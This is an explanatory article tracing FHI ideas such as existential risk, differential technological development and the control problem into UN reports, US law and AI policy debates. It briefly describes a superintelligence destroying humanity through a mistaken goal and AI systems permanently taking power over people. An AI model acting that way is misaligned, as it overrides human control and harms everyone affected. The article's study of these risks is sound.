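# Ideas from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that entered AI governance

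## The institute and the question of where its ideas came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford, in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. He brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to study what the group called "big-picture questions" about humanity: how future technologies might change human life, and which might end it. Several ideas that FHI members coined or developed, and two reports they wrote with people at other institutions, have since become part of how governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks of artificial intelligence.

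Only some of these ideas came from FHI. Others are older than the institute, and many of the two reports' authors never worked there. A word can also reach a government report by many routes, so its appearance in one doesn't show that it came from FHI.

### A three-year project that lasted nineteen

The institute's first funding came from James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, who gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. According to Ough, in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* (2024), a small portion of that gift was enough to fund a few people for three years. Bostrom hired three researchers, including Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist who arrived in January 2006, stayed until the institute closed and wrote its final report.

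AI was not the institute's main focus at first. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalls a small group that took on academically respectable projects partly to pay the bills, the largest being an EU-funded study of the ethics of enhancing human abilities. Members also worked on catastrophes that could threaten the whole species. In 2008 they held a conference on the subject, and Bostrom's co-edited essay collection, *Global Catastrophic Risks*, came out the same year.

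The institute's turn towards AI began with a book Bostrom started in 2009 about threats to humanity's survival in general. The chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became a book of its own, *Superintelligence* (2014). Sandberg dates the institute's change of direction to January 2011, when FHI held its first conference devoted to AI and gave participants an early manuscript of the book. It then hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to do technical work on AI safety. Much of that field is now called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.

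By 2017 the group had come to think that a technical solution might not be enough, since companies and states would still have to adopt it. Adoption is a concern of AI governance, which covers the laws, institutions, standards and company rules that steer how people build and use AI, and the study of them. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, joined to set up a Governance of AI Program. It grew into FHI's largest team and left in 2021 to become an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

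GovAI, an offshoot of the institute, dates its founding to 2018 and counts two predecessors, the Oxford programme and a research group at Yale. Accounts of why it left Oxford differ, though they could both be true. Sandberg writes that the team left to escape restrictions that Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had imposed. GovAI said at the time that it was leaving because Dafoe had the chance of a senior post at the AI company DeepMind and the university would not let him hold both jobs.

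FHI peaked at around 40 staff just before the pandemic. In 2020 the Faculty of Philosophy, FHI's parent department, froze the institute's hiring and fundraising. Researchers left and FHI could not replace them. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

The two parties have explained the closure very differently, and one has given almost no explanation. The Future of Humanity Institute's closing statement cites "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. Sandberg more bluntly describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". He reports that an administrator invented a joke unit, the "Oxford", equal to reading and writing 308 emails, the number it took to get one small grant into FHI's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. But he also partly blames FHI, which he thinks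 neglected university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages.

A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that Oxford regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close the institute after doing so. In *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, an article in the student newspaper Cherwell, a spokesperson called the decision "difficult" and thanked the researchers. Neither statement included a reason. The closest thing to a reason comes second-hand from Bostrom, who told Ough that the university had said it lacked the operational bandwidth to manage FHI. Bostrom had also asked whether the decision was related to a racist email he had sent in 1996, which became public in January 2023 and led to his suspension and an investigation that ended in his favour.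 He said the university told him it was not. Ough adds that Oxford has not contradicted this.

Ough's interviews suggest a deeper mismatch between FHI and the faculty. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told him that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". FHI published many journal papers, but it also spread its ideas through talks, briefings and people, which leave few citations and make its reach harder to measure.

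### What "invented at FHI" can mean

Near the end of his report, Sandberg remarks that many ideas he describes as "originally invented at FHI" are now "almost commonplace" when people discuss humanity's future. He names twelve and adds "numerous concepts in technical AI safety" without specifying them.

Four of the twelve ideas come up in debates about AI policy. *Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. *Differential technological development* means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protective ones arrive first. An *information hazard* is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. The *unilateralist's curse* is that when any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step alone, the step is taken too often, because the actor who most overrates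 it goes ahead. The other eight are singletons, astronomical waste, crucial considerations, exploratory engineering, whole brain emulation, macrostrategy, grand futures and structured transparency.

Sandberg is an insider who co-wrote the main paper on the unilateralist's curse, one of the ideas on his list. He acknowledges this in his preamble, warning that the account "will not be unbiased, nor complete". Before surveying the research, he also concedes that "for many of the topics FHI was not the only early actor" and that outside associates often did most of the work of building the field. The institute's closing statement is also more cautious than his list, describing FHI as "involved in the germination" of ideas such as existential risk and information hazards rather than as their inventor.

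The caution is needed because two of the ideas, existential risk and differential technological development, predate FHI. Both appear in Bostrom's *Existential Risks*, which the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* published in March 2002, three years before the institute opened. His phrasing leaves little doubt that he was proposing his own terms. He defines a class of global, terminal risks and writes "I shall call these existential risks", and in the policy section he recommends "what I want to call differential technological development". The title page gives his address as the Department of Philosophy at Yale.

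Bostrom had presented a version of the text even earlier, in April 2001, at a Palo Alto gathering of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit with a special interest in nanotechnology. Soon afterwards, in a notice on its website titled *Paper Analyzes Human Extinction Scenarios*, he offered readers an expanded draft about "what I call 'existential risks'" and asked for comments. Technology enthusiasts therefore heard the argument well before the Oxford institute existed to develop it.

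Sandberg's own footnote traces differential technological development to the 2002 article, and elsewhere in the report he describes the 2003 paper on astronomical waste (the value lost when humanity delays settling the universe) as "pre-FHI". The 2002 article also uses the word "singleton" for a world order with one independent agent at its highest level. So at least four of his twelve concepts were in print before FHI existed. A fifth is exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what machines not yet built could do. Sandberg credits it to Eric Drexler, who was already famous for his work on nanotechnology when he joined FHI in 2011.

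Small errors in the record make the misattribution easy. The copy of the article on Bostrom's own website now gives his affiliation as Oxford instead of Yale. Oxford's research repository also lists Bostrom (2002), but notes that he was at Yale when it appeared. The subheading of Ough's magazine history credits the Oxford centre with having "brought us the concept of existential risk", and the article places Bostrom at Oxford by 2001. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a chapter of Ough's later book (Ough 2025), says only that Bostrom had arrived there by 2003, which fits the Yale title page better.

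Sandberg's claim still has substance, but as a claim about developing ideas rather than inventing them. A name in a little-known online journal becomes a research field only if people keep working on it, and FHI paid people to do that for nineteen years. Elsewhere in the report, Sandberg makes a claim that is much easier to defend, that others had thought about human extinction before but FHI pioneered its systematic study. The institute's contribution to existential risk was those years of developing the idea, from the 2008 essay collection to *The Precipice* (2020), a book for general readers by Bostrom's colleague Toby Ord.

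Sandberg's list omits two other ideas that matter for AI policy. The *control problem* is how the makers of a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms the best humans in practically every field, can ensure that it does what they intend. Bostrom gave it its fullest treatment in *Superintelligence*, but the 2002 article already briefly describes a badly programmed superintelligence that destroys humanity in pursuit of a mistaken goal. The *vulnerable world hypothesis*, from a 2019 paper, is that continued technological development will reach capabilities that devastate civilization by default unless policing and global governance change greatly.

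The two joint reports raise a different difficulty, because FHI shared the work with other institutions. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), on the deliberate use of AI to harm others, grew out of a workshop that FHI organized. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at FHI, and his co-authors included people at Cambridge and at the AI company OpenAI. Brundage had moved to OpenAI by the time of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), which deals with statements by AI developers that outsiders can check against evidence. FHI's publication list includes both reports, but the "Key FHI Papers" in the closing statement include the 2018 report and not the 2020 one, so the institute's members seem to have regarded the second as less theirs.

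| Case | First full statement | Authors | Where they worked then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risk | *Existential Risks*, 2002 | Bostrom | Yale |
| Differential technological development | The same article, 2002 | Bostrom | Yale |
| Information hazard | *Information Hazards*, 2011 | Bostrom | FHI |
| Unilateralist's curse | *The Unilateralist's Curse*, 2016 | Bostrom, Thomas Douglas, Sandberg | FHI; Douglas at Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics |
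| Control problem | *Superintelligence*, 2014 | Bostrom | FHI |
| Vulnerable world hypothesis | *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, 2019 | Bostrom | FHI |
| Malicious use of AI | *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, 2018 | Brundage and many others | FHI, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere |
| Verifiable claims | *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, 2020 | Brundage and many others | OpenAI, Cambridge and elsewhere |

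Publication dates can lag behind use. Armstrong, for instance, had used the phrase "Unilateralist's Curse" in a paper's title by 2012, four years before the journal article appeared.

Bostrom stands out in the table more than the institute does. He wrote the founding texts of five of the six ideas alone and co-wrote the sixth. But a sole author can still draw on colleagues' ideas. Sandberg describes a study group at FHI that discussed *Superintelligence* while Bostrom was writing it and also produced its own papers, and those discussions probably influenced the book.

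### How to tell whether an idea travelled

Tracing an idea from FHI into AI governance means establishing both where the idea originated and whether that source influenced a law, official report or company policy. Much recent AI policy concerns frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability of their time. The people who write such policy draw on computer security, arms control, product safety law and many other fields besides philosophy, so their text can resemble an FHI paper for several reasons.

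A hypothetical health ministry could write guidance for laboratories that study dangerous viruses in three ways. In the first version, it warns of "information hazards" and includes no footnotes. In the second, it never uses that phrase but tells laboratories to hold back accurate results that would help an attacker. In the third, it gives the same instruction as in the second and cites Bostrom's 2011 paper in a footnote.

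Where the ministry uses the term, somebody there evidently knew the vocabulary, but the text doesn't show whether the drafter had read Bostrom or had picked up the phrase from a colleague at a biosecurity meeting, who may not have known its origin either. The case for influence is weakest where the ministry uses the idea under another name. Governments were keeping weapons research secret long before 2011, and an official could arrive at the same rule from that tradition or from common sense. A footnote citing the source is the only direct evidence of a link, because it shows that somebody involved knew of the paper and thought it worth naming.

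A citation does not show that the guidance would have read differently without the paper, because drafters sometimes settle the policy first and look for references afterwards. Citations can also understate FHI's influence. Sandberg reports that several junior FHI researchers went on secondment to government to advise on technology policy, and advice given in person can change a document without being cited in it.

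## Existential risk and its entry into government documents

The phrase "existential risk" now appears in a US statute and in several United Nations documents. Bostrom used it to mean anything that would permanently ruin humanity's prospects, whether or not people survived. Officials usually use it to mean only extinction, and some never define it.

### What counts as existential

Bostrom reached his 2002 definition by sorting risks by scope, meaning how many people a disaster would affect, and intensity, meaning how badly it would affect each of them. This produced six categories, and he gave an example for each of the first five.

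| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

"Terminal" covers death and also harms that permanently ruin people's lives, such as a life sentence or enslavement. An existential risk is therefore one that would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

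Bostrom judges the probability of an existential risk by what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test in 1945, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This was physically impossible, but he still counts the test as an existential risk because nobody could yet rule it out.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) enlarged the grid. Scope now extended to pan-generational harms, which affect all or almost all future generations. Severity ran from imperceptible through endurable to crushing, and an existential risk had to be both pan-generational and crushing. He also reworded the definition to cover "premature" extinction and the loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". He counts extinction in the very distant future as a success if humanity has by then achieved a good part of what it could.

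The definition covers more than extinction because Bostrom measures a disaster by the future it would destroy rather than the number of people it would kill. That future could be lost even if people or their successors survive. In permanent stagnation, humanity never develops the technology it could have had, perhaps because it cannot rebuild after a collapse or because a stable world regime blocks further progress. In a flawed realization, humanity develops that technology but wastes it. His example is a wealthy world where machines have replaced people but have no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys the wealth. After extinction and these two, his fourth class is subsequent ruination, in which a civilization starts well and later goes irreversibly wrong.

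This breadth makes the concept partly a value judgement, as Bostrom accepts. People have to agree on what makes a future good before they can identify a flawed realization, though they can recognise extinction without such agreement. Bostrom also uses "humanity" to mean intelligent life that began on Earth, not our biological species. If people changed themselves into something else, that might not be a catastrophe, but permanently preventing such a change might be one.

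"Potential" is also hard to define. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves asks whether the definition should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probability. If a collapse left survivors with a one-in-a-thousand chance of rebuilding, their potential would in one sense be intact, because a great future would still be possible, but almost all the expected value would be gone.

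### Why a tiny reduction in risk could matter so much

The case for giving these risks priority is older than the term. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would see the greatest difference between peace and the first war. Parfit saw a greater difference between the two wars, because only the second would end human history, which might otherwise continue for another billion years.

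Bostrom quotes the passage and turns it into arithmetic:

1. Suppose the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time. That leaves room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length.
2. An existential catastrophe now would forfeit them.
3. Suppose somebody reduces the probability of that catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million.
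4. Multiplying the two gives an expected gain of 10⁸ lives, or 100 million.

This is his cautious version. If civilization spreads through space and most minds run on computers, he puts the total at 10⁵² lives or more. He then supposes that this figure has only a 1% chance of being right, and that somebody reduces the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point. The gain, he writes, is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. (His inputs actually give a number ten billion times larger still, though the argument hardly needs it.)

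From this he derives a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. He intends it for people trying to benefit humanity as a whole, and says it is not an absolute principle, since there are other moral ends.

The argument assumes that lives normally have positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. It also assumes that the value of a life does not depend on when it is lived, or on whether the person already exists or will exist only if we make certain choices. Many philosophers reject the assumption about existence. They hold that an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and that people who never exist miss nothing. If only the eight billion or so people alive today count, the same reduction in risk is worth about 80 lives rather than 100 million.

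Bostrom replies that other moral views also condemn existential catastrophe. The philosopher Robert Adams, for example, preferred to ground our obligations in loyalty to the future of humanity as a shared project, which a catastrophe would end or badly damage. People may also have a duty to pass on what earlier generations left them. These arguments support caring about extinction, but they do not support the calculation based on the number of future people. As Bostrom acknowledges, the priority the problem deserves may vary substantially between moral theories. Without the premises about future people, preventing extinction is one serious aim to weigh against others.

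The argument also depends on humanity being fairly safe afterwards, as the philosopher David Thorstad argued in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If every century carries a one-in-six chance of catastrophe, humanity can expect to survive about five more centuries. Eliminating this century's risk would add only one century to that, far short of a billion years, because the later risks would remain.

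Bostrom expects the danger to fall. He argues that once there are self-sustaining colonies in space, no disaster confined to one planet could wipe out humanity, and that a technologically mature civilization would have fewer dangerous discoveries left to make. He may be right, but the enormous numbers then depend on a forecast about the distant future as well as on ethics.

### Toby Ord's estimates

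In 2002 Bostrom wrote that, in his "subjective opinion", it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential catastrophe below 25%. In 2013 he reported that people who had examined the question typically put the risk for this century at 10–20%.

The best-known estimates of existential risk are in *The Precipice* (2020), by Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. The largest risk was from artificial intelligence not aligned with human values, at one in ten. He gave engineered pandemics one in thirty, and nuclear war and climate change about one in a thousand each. Ord presented these figures as his own judgements and warned that each could easily be three times too high or too low.

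Readers have sometimes misdescribed Ord's one-in-six estimate. The book-summary service getAbstract calls it the chance that "civilization collapses", but Ord counts a collapse only if humanity can never recover from it.

Ord's 10% figure for AI is the product of two estimates. In an interview published as *#72* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he gave roughly a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century and a 20% chance that, if they do, they lose control of their future. Breaking the figure down makes his assumptions easier to see, but both estimates are still judgements.

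Ord estimates natural risks more methodically, using humanity's survival record. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If the natural risk of extinction had been one in 300 per century, the species would have had only about one chance in a thousand of lasting this long. He therefore treats one in 300 as an upper bound, and thinks the true figure is probably one in 2,000 or lower. Bostrom had pointed out a weakness in this kind of reasoning in 2002, which is that only survivors are around to do it.

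No such bound exists for the dangers people have created. As Ord points out, we can infer very little about the risk of nuclear catastrophe over a century from 75 years without one, and nobody has any track record with machines more intelligent than people. Critics therefore object that the numbers make guesses look more precise than they are. Bostrom concedes that no rigorous statistical or scientific method can assign precise probabilities to these scenarios, but argues that a risk does not become negligible because it is hard to quantify, just as a cave is unsafe to enter if you can't tell whether it contains a hungry lion, even if it later turns out to be empty.

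The lion example is a good reason to take AI risk seriously without a reliable number, but a much weaker reason to accept Ord's ranking of AI as a hundred times as dangerous as nuclear war. Someone dividing a budget between the two would need that ratio, and it is the part with the least evidence.

More structured methods have not settled the question. In a forecasting tournament that Ezra Karger and colleagues reported in 2023, the median specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median "superforecaster", a generalist with a strong record of predicting world events, gave 0.38%, and months of debate barely narrowed the gap. But the superforecasters' record on AI gives some reason to doubt their estimate. They gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, compared with the specialists' 8.6%, and AI reached the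 gold-medal standard in July 2025.

### From Oxford to the United Nations

Ord himself wrote about the concept for the UN, in a signed essay in the *Human Development Report 2020* from the UN Development Programme (UNDP). He defines an existential risk as one that threatens "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential". His definition is as broad as Bostrom's and includes unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. A note credits Bostrom's 2002 article with introducing the concept and lists earlier work on the ethics of human extinction by Parfit, Carl Sagan, Jonathan Schell and John Leslie.

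Ord also fitted the idea to his hosts' interests. He described protecting humanity's potential as a kind of sustainability, with a limited "risk budget" that has to last for all of human history. He explained the neglect of the problem in terms familiar to development economists, arguing that safety from extinction is a global public good, so each country gains only a fraction of the benefit from paying for it and is tempted to leave the cost to others.

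Ord's essay says little about AI, although his book rated it the greatest danger. AI shares one sentence with nanotechnology and has no probability attached, while asteroids get three paragraphs and a table. The essay also does not commit the UN to anything. The UNDP's disclaimer states that the report's findings are not the official position of the agency or of the member states on its board. The essay cites Bostrom directly in a UN publication, but Ord was his colleague at the Future of Humanity Institute. When the essay came out, Ord told the institute that the UN had engaged a good deal with individual risks but less with "existential risk as a whole".

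The following September, in *PM speech at the UN General Assembly*, Britain's prime minister compared humanity to a sixteen-year-old and quoted Ord's line "we are just old enough to get ourselves into serious trouble" (Johnson, 2021). The quotation shows that somebody in Downing Street knew Ord's work, but Johnson used it to build support for the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. He never used the phrase "existential risk", and he mentioned AI only as a way to improve food production.

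Stronger evidence comes from *Our Common Agenda* (2021), a report by UN Secretary-General António Guterres published the same month. He wrote that some global risks "are even existential", and explained the word by saying that nuclear weapons had given humanity the power to cause its own extinction. He called for work to "better define" extreme, catastrophic and existential risks, but added that governments could not wait for agreed definitions before acting. The report itself shows why he wanted definitions, since it elsewhere calls large-scale disinformation an existential risk to humanity, which fits neither extinction nor, without much more argument, Bostrom's definition.

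The United Nations' separate list of sources for the report, *Acknowledgments and selected references*, includes *The Precipice* but not Bostrom. Ord had also contributed advice as an outside expert. Bostrom's idea therefore seems to have reached Guterres through Ord's book and advice, and it lost part of its meaning.

Guterres's proposal for a regular report on global risks was carried out, and the United Nations' *Global Risk Report* names *Our Common Agenda* as the origin of its concept. In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Pact for the Future, which warns of "rising catastrophic and existential risks" but still does not define the term. Member states negotiated the pact line by line, so it carries more political weight than a Secretary-General's report.

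### Extinction in law and in public debate

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act defines existential risk as "the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction". It uses "global catastrophic risk" for events that could seriously harm or set back civilization worldwide. Congress told the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess the existential and global catastrophic risks of the next thirty years, including threats from emerging technologies. The act is evidence that the vocabulary had reached Washington, but it cites no philosopher, so it doesn't show that anyone there had read Bostrom.

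Writers were already using the narrower meaning before Congress did. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an article from the technology-ethics institute IEET, had noted that the term was more often used for extinction alone, and gave a definition from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk as an example.

The narrow American definition is attractive to lawmakers because killing everyone alive is terrible on almost any moral view. They need no position on the value of people who might live in a million years, or on what a flawed future would look like. But the definition excludes a future in which AI systems take power permanently and keep people alive in reduced circumstances, which Bostrom would call an existential catastrophe.

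The best-known public statement on the subject also refers to extinction. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a single sentence that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and put the danger alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted it in her annual address to the European Parliament. The phrase "global priority" also appears in the title of Bostrom's 2013 paper, but it is a common phrase and may not have come from there.

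Recent AI law covers harms far smaller than extinction. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, sets a threshold that regulators can apply. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The possibility of extinction has meanwhile become an ordinary political issue. On 14 September 2026, President Donald Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported, but by early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", according to Reuters. In a Quinnipiac University poll that September, which Our World in Data included in a comparison of five surveys, 73% of Americans said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The poll measured concern,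 not whether people thought extinction was likely. Like the American statute, the question was about survival and not humanity's potential.

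## Differential technological development, or changing the order in which technologies arrive

In 2002 Bostrom doubted that bans on technologies that could end humanity would hold. He argued that a technology with large commercial potential is probably impossible to stop in a world of many independent states and limited surveillance, especially if making it requires no rare materials or large factory. An imperfectly enforced ban is sometimes enough. The ozone layer, for example, can recover even if a few firms illegally go on making ozone-destroying chemicals. But a single release of a machine that copies itself in the wild could be fatal.

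Bostrom was joining a debate among technologists. Two years earlier Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, had urged researchers in *Wired* magazine to give up the most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. Bostrom cites the article and thanks Joy for discussions. He proposed accepting that most inventions will come and trying to change the order in which they arrive. He argued that policy should slow the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate beneficial ones, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". For example, vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors should arrive before new biological weapons do. Defences against destructive nanomachines should be in place before many independent powers can build them, because a technology is hard to withdraw once many people have it.

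The idea is much older than its name. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* begins with the followers of Mo Zi, a philosopher of China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbours and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege, hoping to make aggressive war impractical.

### If everything gets invented in the end

The proposal rests on what Bostrom calls the technological completion conjecture in *Superintelligence* (2014). He conjectures that unless scientific and technological work effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture is about the very long run and does not specify dates. For example, Charles Babbage conceived a calculating machine in the 1820s, and engineers built most of it only in 1991, although Sandberg notes that the workshops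 of Babbage's own day could probably have built it.

The book also restates the policy as a general principle. The goal in the 2002 article was to slow the "implementation" of dangerous technologies, whereas the 2014 version aims to slow their development, especially when they raise existential risk, and to speed up technologies that reduce the existential risks from nature or from other technologies.

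The premise holds only to the extent that bans fail. Sandberg surveyed past attempts and found mixed results, with no ban completely effective. The US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed, because anyone could copy the code. An international ban on blinding laser weapons, which diplomats agreed in 1995 before any army had used them, has held fairly well. He concludes that bans can work when the technology needs large and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when one authority controls the decision. They tend to fail when the technology is cheap, easy to hide, and wanted by many people.

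The physicist Michael Nielsen, in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024), thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. He compares them to house locks, which are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. He also points to nuclear power, where public opposition seems to have stopped or long delayed some designs by making them expensive to develop. On his account, a technology's commercial potential depends partly on what the public will tolerate. This weakens the first step of Bostrom's argument but has little effect on the second, because the principle already involves delaying some technologies.

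### Counting the years of exposure

Suppose a cheap way to make a deadly new virus arrives in 2040, and a vaccine that protects against any such virus arrives in 2050. For ten years, anyone with the method could start a pandemic that nobody could stop. If the vaccine arrives first, there is no such period. The table adds an invented 2% chance of catastrophe for each year without a defence.

| Scenario | Weapon arrives | Defence arrives | Years exposed | Total chance of catastrophe |
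|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 2040 | 2050 | 10 | 18% |
| Everything five years later | 2045 | 2055 | 10 | 18% |
| Weapon four years later, defence three years earlier | 2044 | 2047 | 3 | 6% |
| Order reversed | 2050 | 2040 | 0 | 0% |

In this example, slowing all research by five years only postpones the danger, because the risk depends on the gap between the arrival of the weapon and the vaccine. Policy can be useful without reversing the order. In the third scenario the weapon still comes first, but the risk falls by two thirds. The table favours the defence by assuming that a perfect vaccine reaches everybody on the day it is invented. If distribution took four years, the first three scenarios would each have four more years of exposure.

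Chinese sources document inoculation against smallpox from 1549, and Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long-range sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, he writes, they would have prevented the massive pandemics that followed Europeans to the Americas.

*Superintelligence* also distinguishes between state risks and step risks. A state risk, like the one in the table, builds up over time. A step risk comes with a transition, and its size depends mainly on how well people have prepared. Bostrom treats the arrival of superintelligence largely as a step risk. Extra years before it arrives are valuable only if people use them, for example to work on the control problem, and the world stays exposed to other dangers in the meantime.

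### Safety, defensive and substitute technologies

For twenty years the principle appeared only as a paragraph or a chapter in Bostrom's work, and it was familiar mainly to people close to FHI. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022), whose five authors included Sandberg and Dafoe, was an attempt to make the principle usable by research funders. The paper distinguishes three classes of technology that reduce risk, and Sandberg's chapter, which draws on the same work, gives examples.

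A safety technology modifies the dangerous technology itself. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with permissive action links, coded locks that prevent unauthorized use. Sandberg adds that the military resented the locks, took years to adopt them, and may have deliberately set the codes to all zeros. He concludes that safety features often do little when people add them late, which is the same argument about order applied to a single technology.

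A defensive technology limits the harm a dangerous technology can do without changing the dangerous technology itself. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. A large enough quantum computer could break nearly all the encryption now in use, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are working to put quantum-resistant encryption in place before anyone builds one.

Substitute technologies provide the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does in place of coal. Solar power is also Sandberg's best evidence that policy can change when a technology arrives. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number shipped, so early support helped make an uncompetitive product competitive. He finds this more instructive than the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings. Those projects probably brought their goals forward by a decade or more, but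 each took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget.

In AI, alignment research is a safety technology. A program that finds and repairs flaws in hospital software is a defensive technology. A narrow system that designs drugs but cannot act on its own might substitute for a more dangerous general system.

Speeding up protective technologies is politically easier than slowing down dangerous ones. A single funder can pay for a vaccine even if every other funder thinks it is a waste of money, but delaying a dangerous technology works only if nearly everyone takes part. Researchers also welcome new grants, while they fight cuts to existing funding.

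The five authors made more modest claims for the idea as they revised the paper. The first version of *Differential technology development* proposed a "responsible innovation principle", but by December 2023 the abstract described "one lens" that might suggest options for wider consideration. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed the approach and dropped Bostrom's term from the title, so searching policy documents for his phrase could miss people who took the idea from this paper. The new name's abbreviation, RSI, can also cause confusion because AI companies use it for recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems building better AI systems.

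Even insiders have dated the concept twelve years too late. The preprint's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, traces it to *Superintelligence*, as does Sandberg's chapter.

### Which technologies are protective?

Applying the principle means predicting what an invention will do, and people have often predicted badly. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, was asked whether it would make war more terrible and answered that it would make war impossible. In the 1960s the Soviet physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev worked on surfaces that do not reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep his work secret, and American engineers translated it and used it to develop the stealth bomber.

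Sandberg presents both stories as evidence against his own position, then argues that some technologies are easier to predict. Physicists could foresee that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than conventional ones because nuclear reactions release so much more energy than chemical reactions. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves in small steps or spreads slowly enough for people to watch its effects.

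Nielsen's deeper doubt is that technologies can be hard to classify as defensive or offensive, which is a problem for the principle's common shorthand, "defence before offence". President Reagan's proposed missile shield appeared defensive, but many analysts thought it would make nuclear war more likely, since a country safe from retaliation has less reason not to strike first. The ability to strike back after a nuclear attack is a means of mass destruction, but its purpose is to prevent such an attack. Brain-computer interfaces might help people keep up with AI, or they might give companies and governments a way to influence people's thoughts. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side. Nielsen reports that well-informed people often think the answer in such cases is obvious but disagree about what it is.

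The most awkward example is superintelligence, which Bostrom included in his 2002 list of technologies to accelerate. He reasoned that it would have to be faced eventually and that getting it early would help against other dangers, for instance by shortening the period between destructive nanomachines and adequate defences, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer. Nielsen replies that a superintelligence might help attackers more than defenders, and suspects that few people today would count building one as protective. He also wonders whether such lists just follow the fears of the day, since in 2002 many people were publicly worried about nanotechnology and fewer about AI.

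In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom still preferred superintelligence to arrive before advanced nanotechnology, but he had come to think that faster progress in computer hardware was probably undesirable because it would leave less time to solve the control problem. The 2002 list also included surveillance, which Nielsen expects to increase risk by default.

Nielsen still accepts the idea of differential technological development. Fire-resistant building materials and safer aircraft clearly reduce risk, and he thinks vaccines do too on balance. He wants independent reviewers to regularly reassess anything that funders support as protective. After three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed within a year, other manufacturers quickly learned to build safer aircraft because customers could see the danger and refuse to fly. Nielsen calls this a safety loop. It works poorly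 when the harm falls on third parties, takes decades to appear or is hard to measure. He argues that support for protective technologies is most needed in those cases, which include most of the catastrophes that worry Bostrom.

Some technologies are both protective and dangerous. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a tool that detects software flaws can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. In 2002 Bostrom called developments that help both sides equally "neutral" for security, unless countries "we identify as responsible" make them first. By this reasoning, a dual-use tool's effect on security depends on who gets it first, and someone has to decide which countries are responsible.

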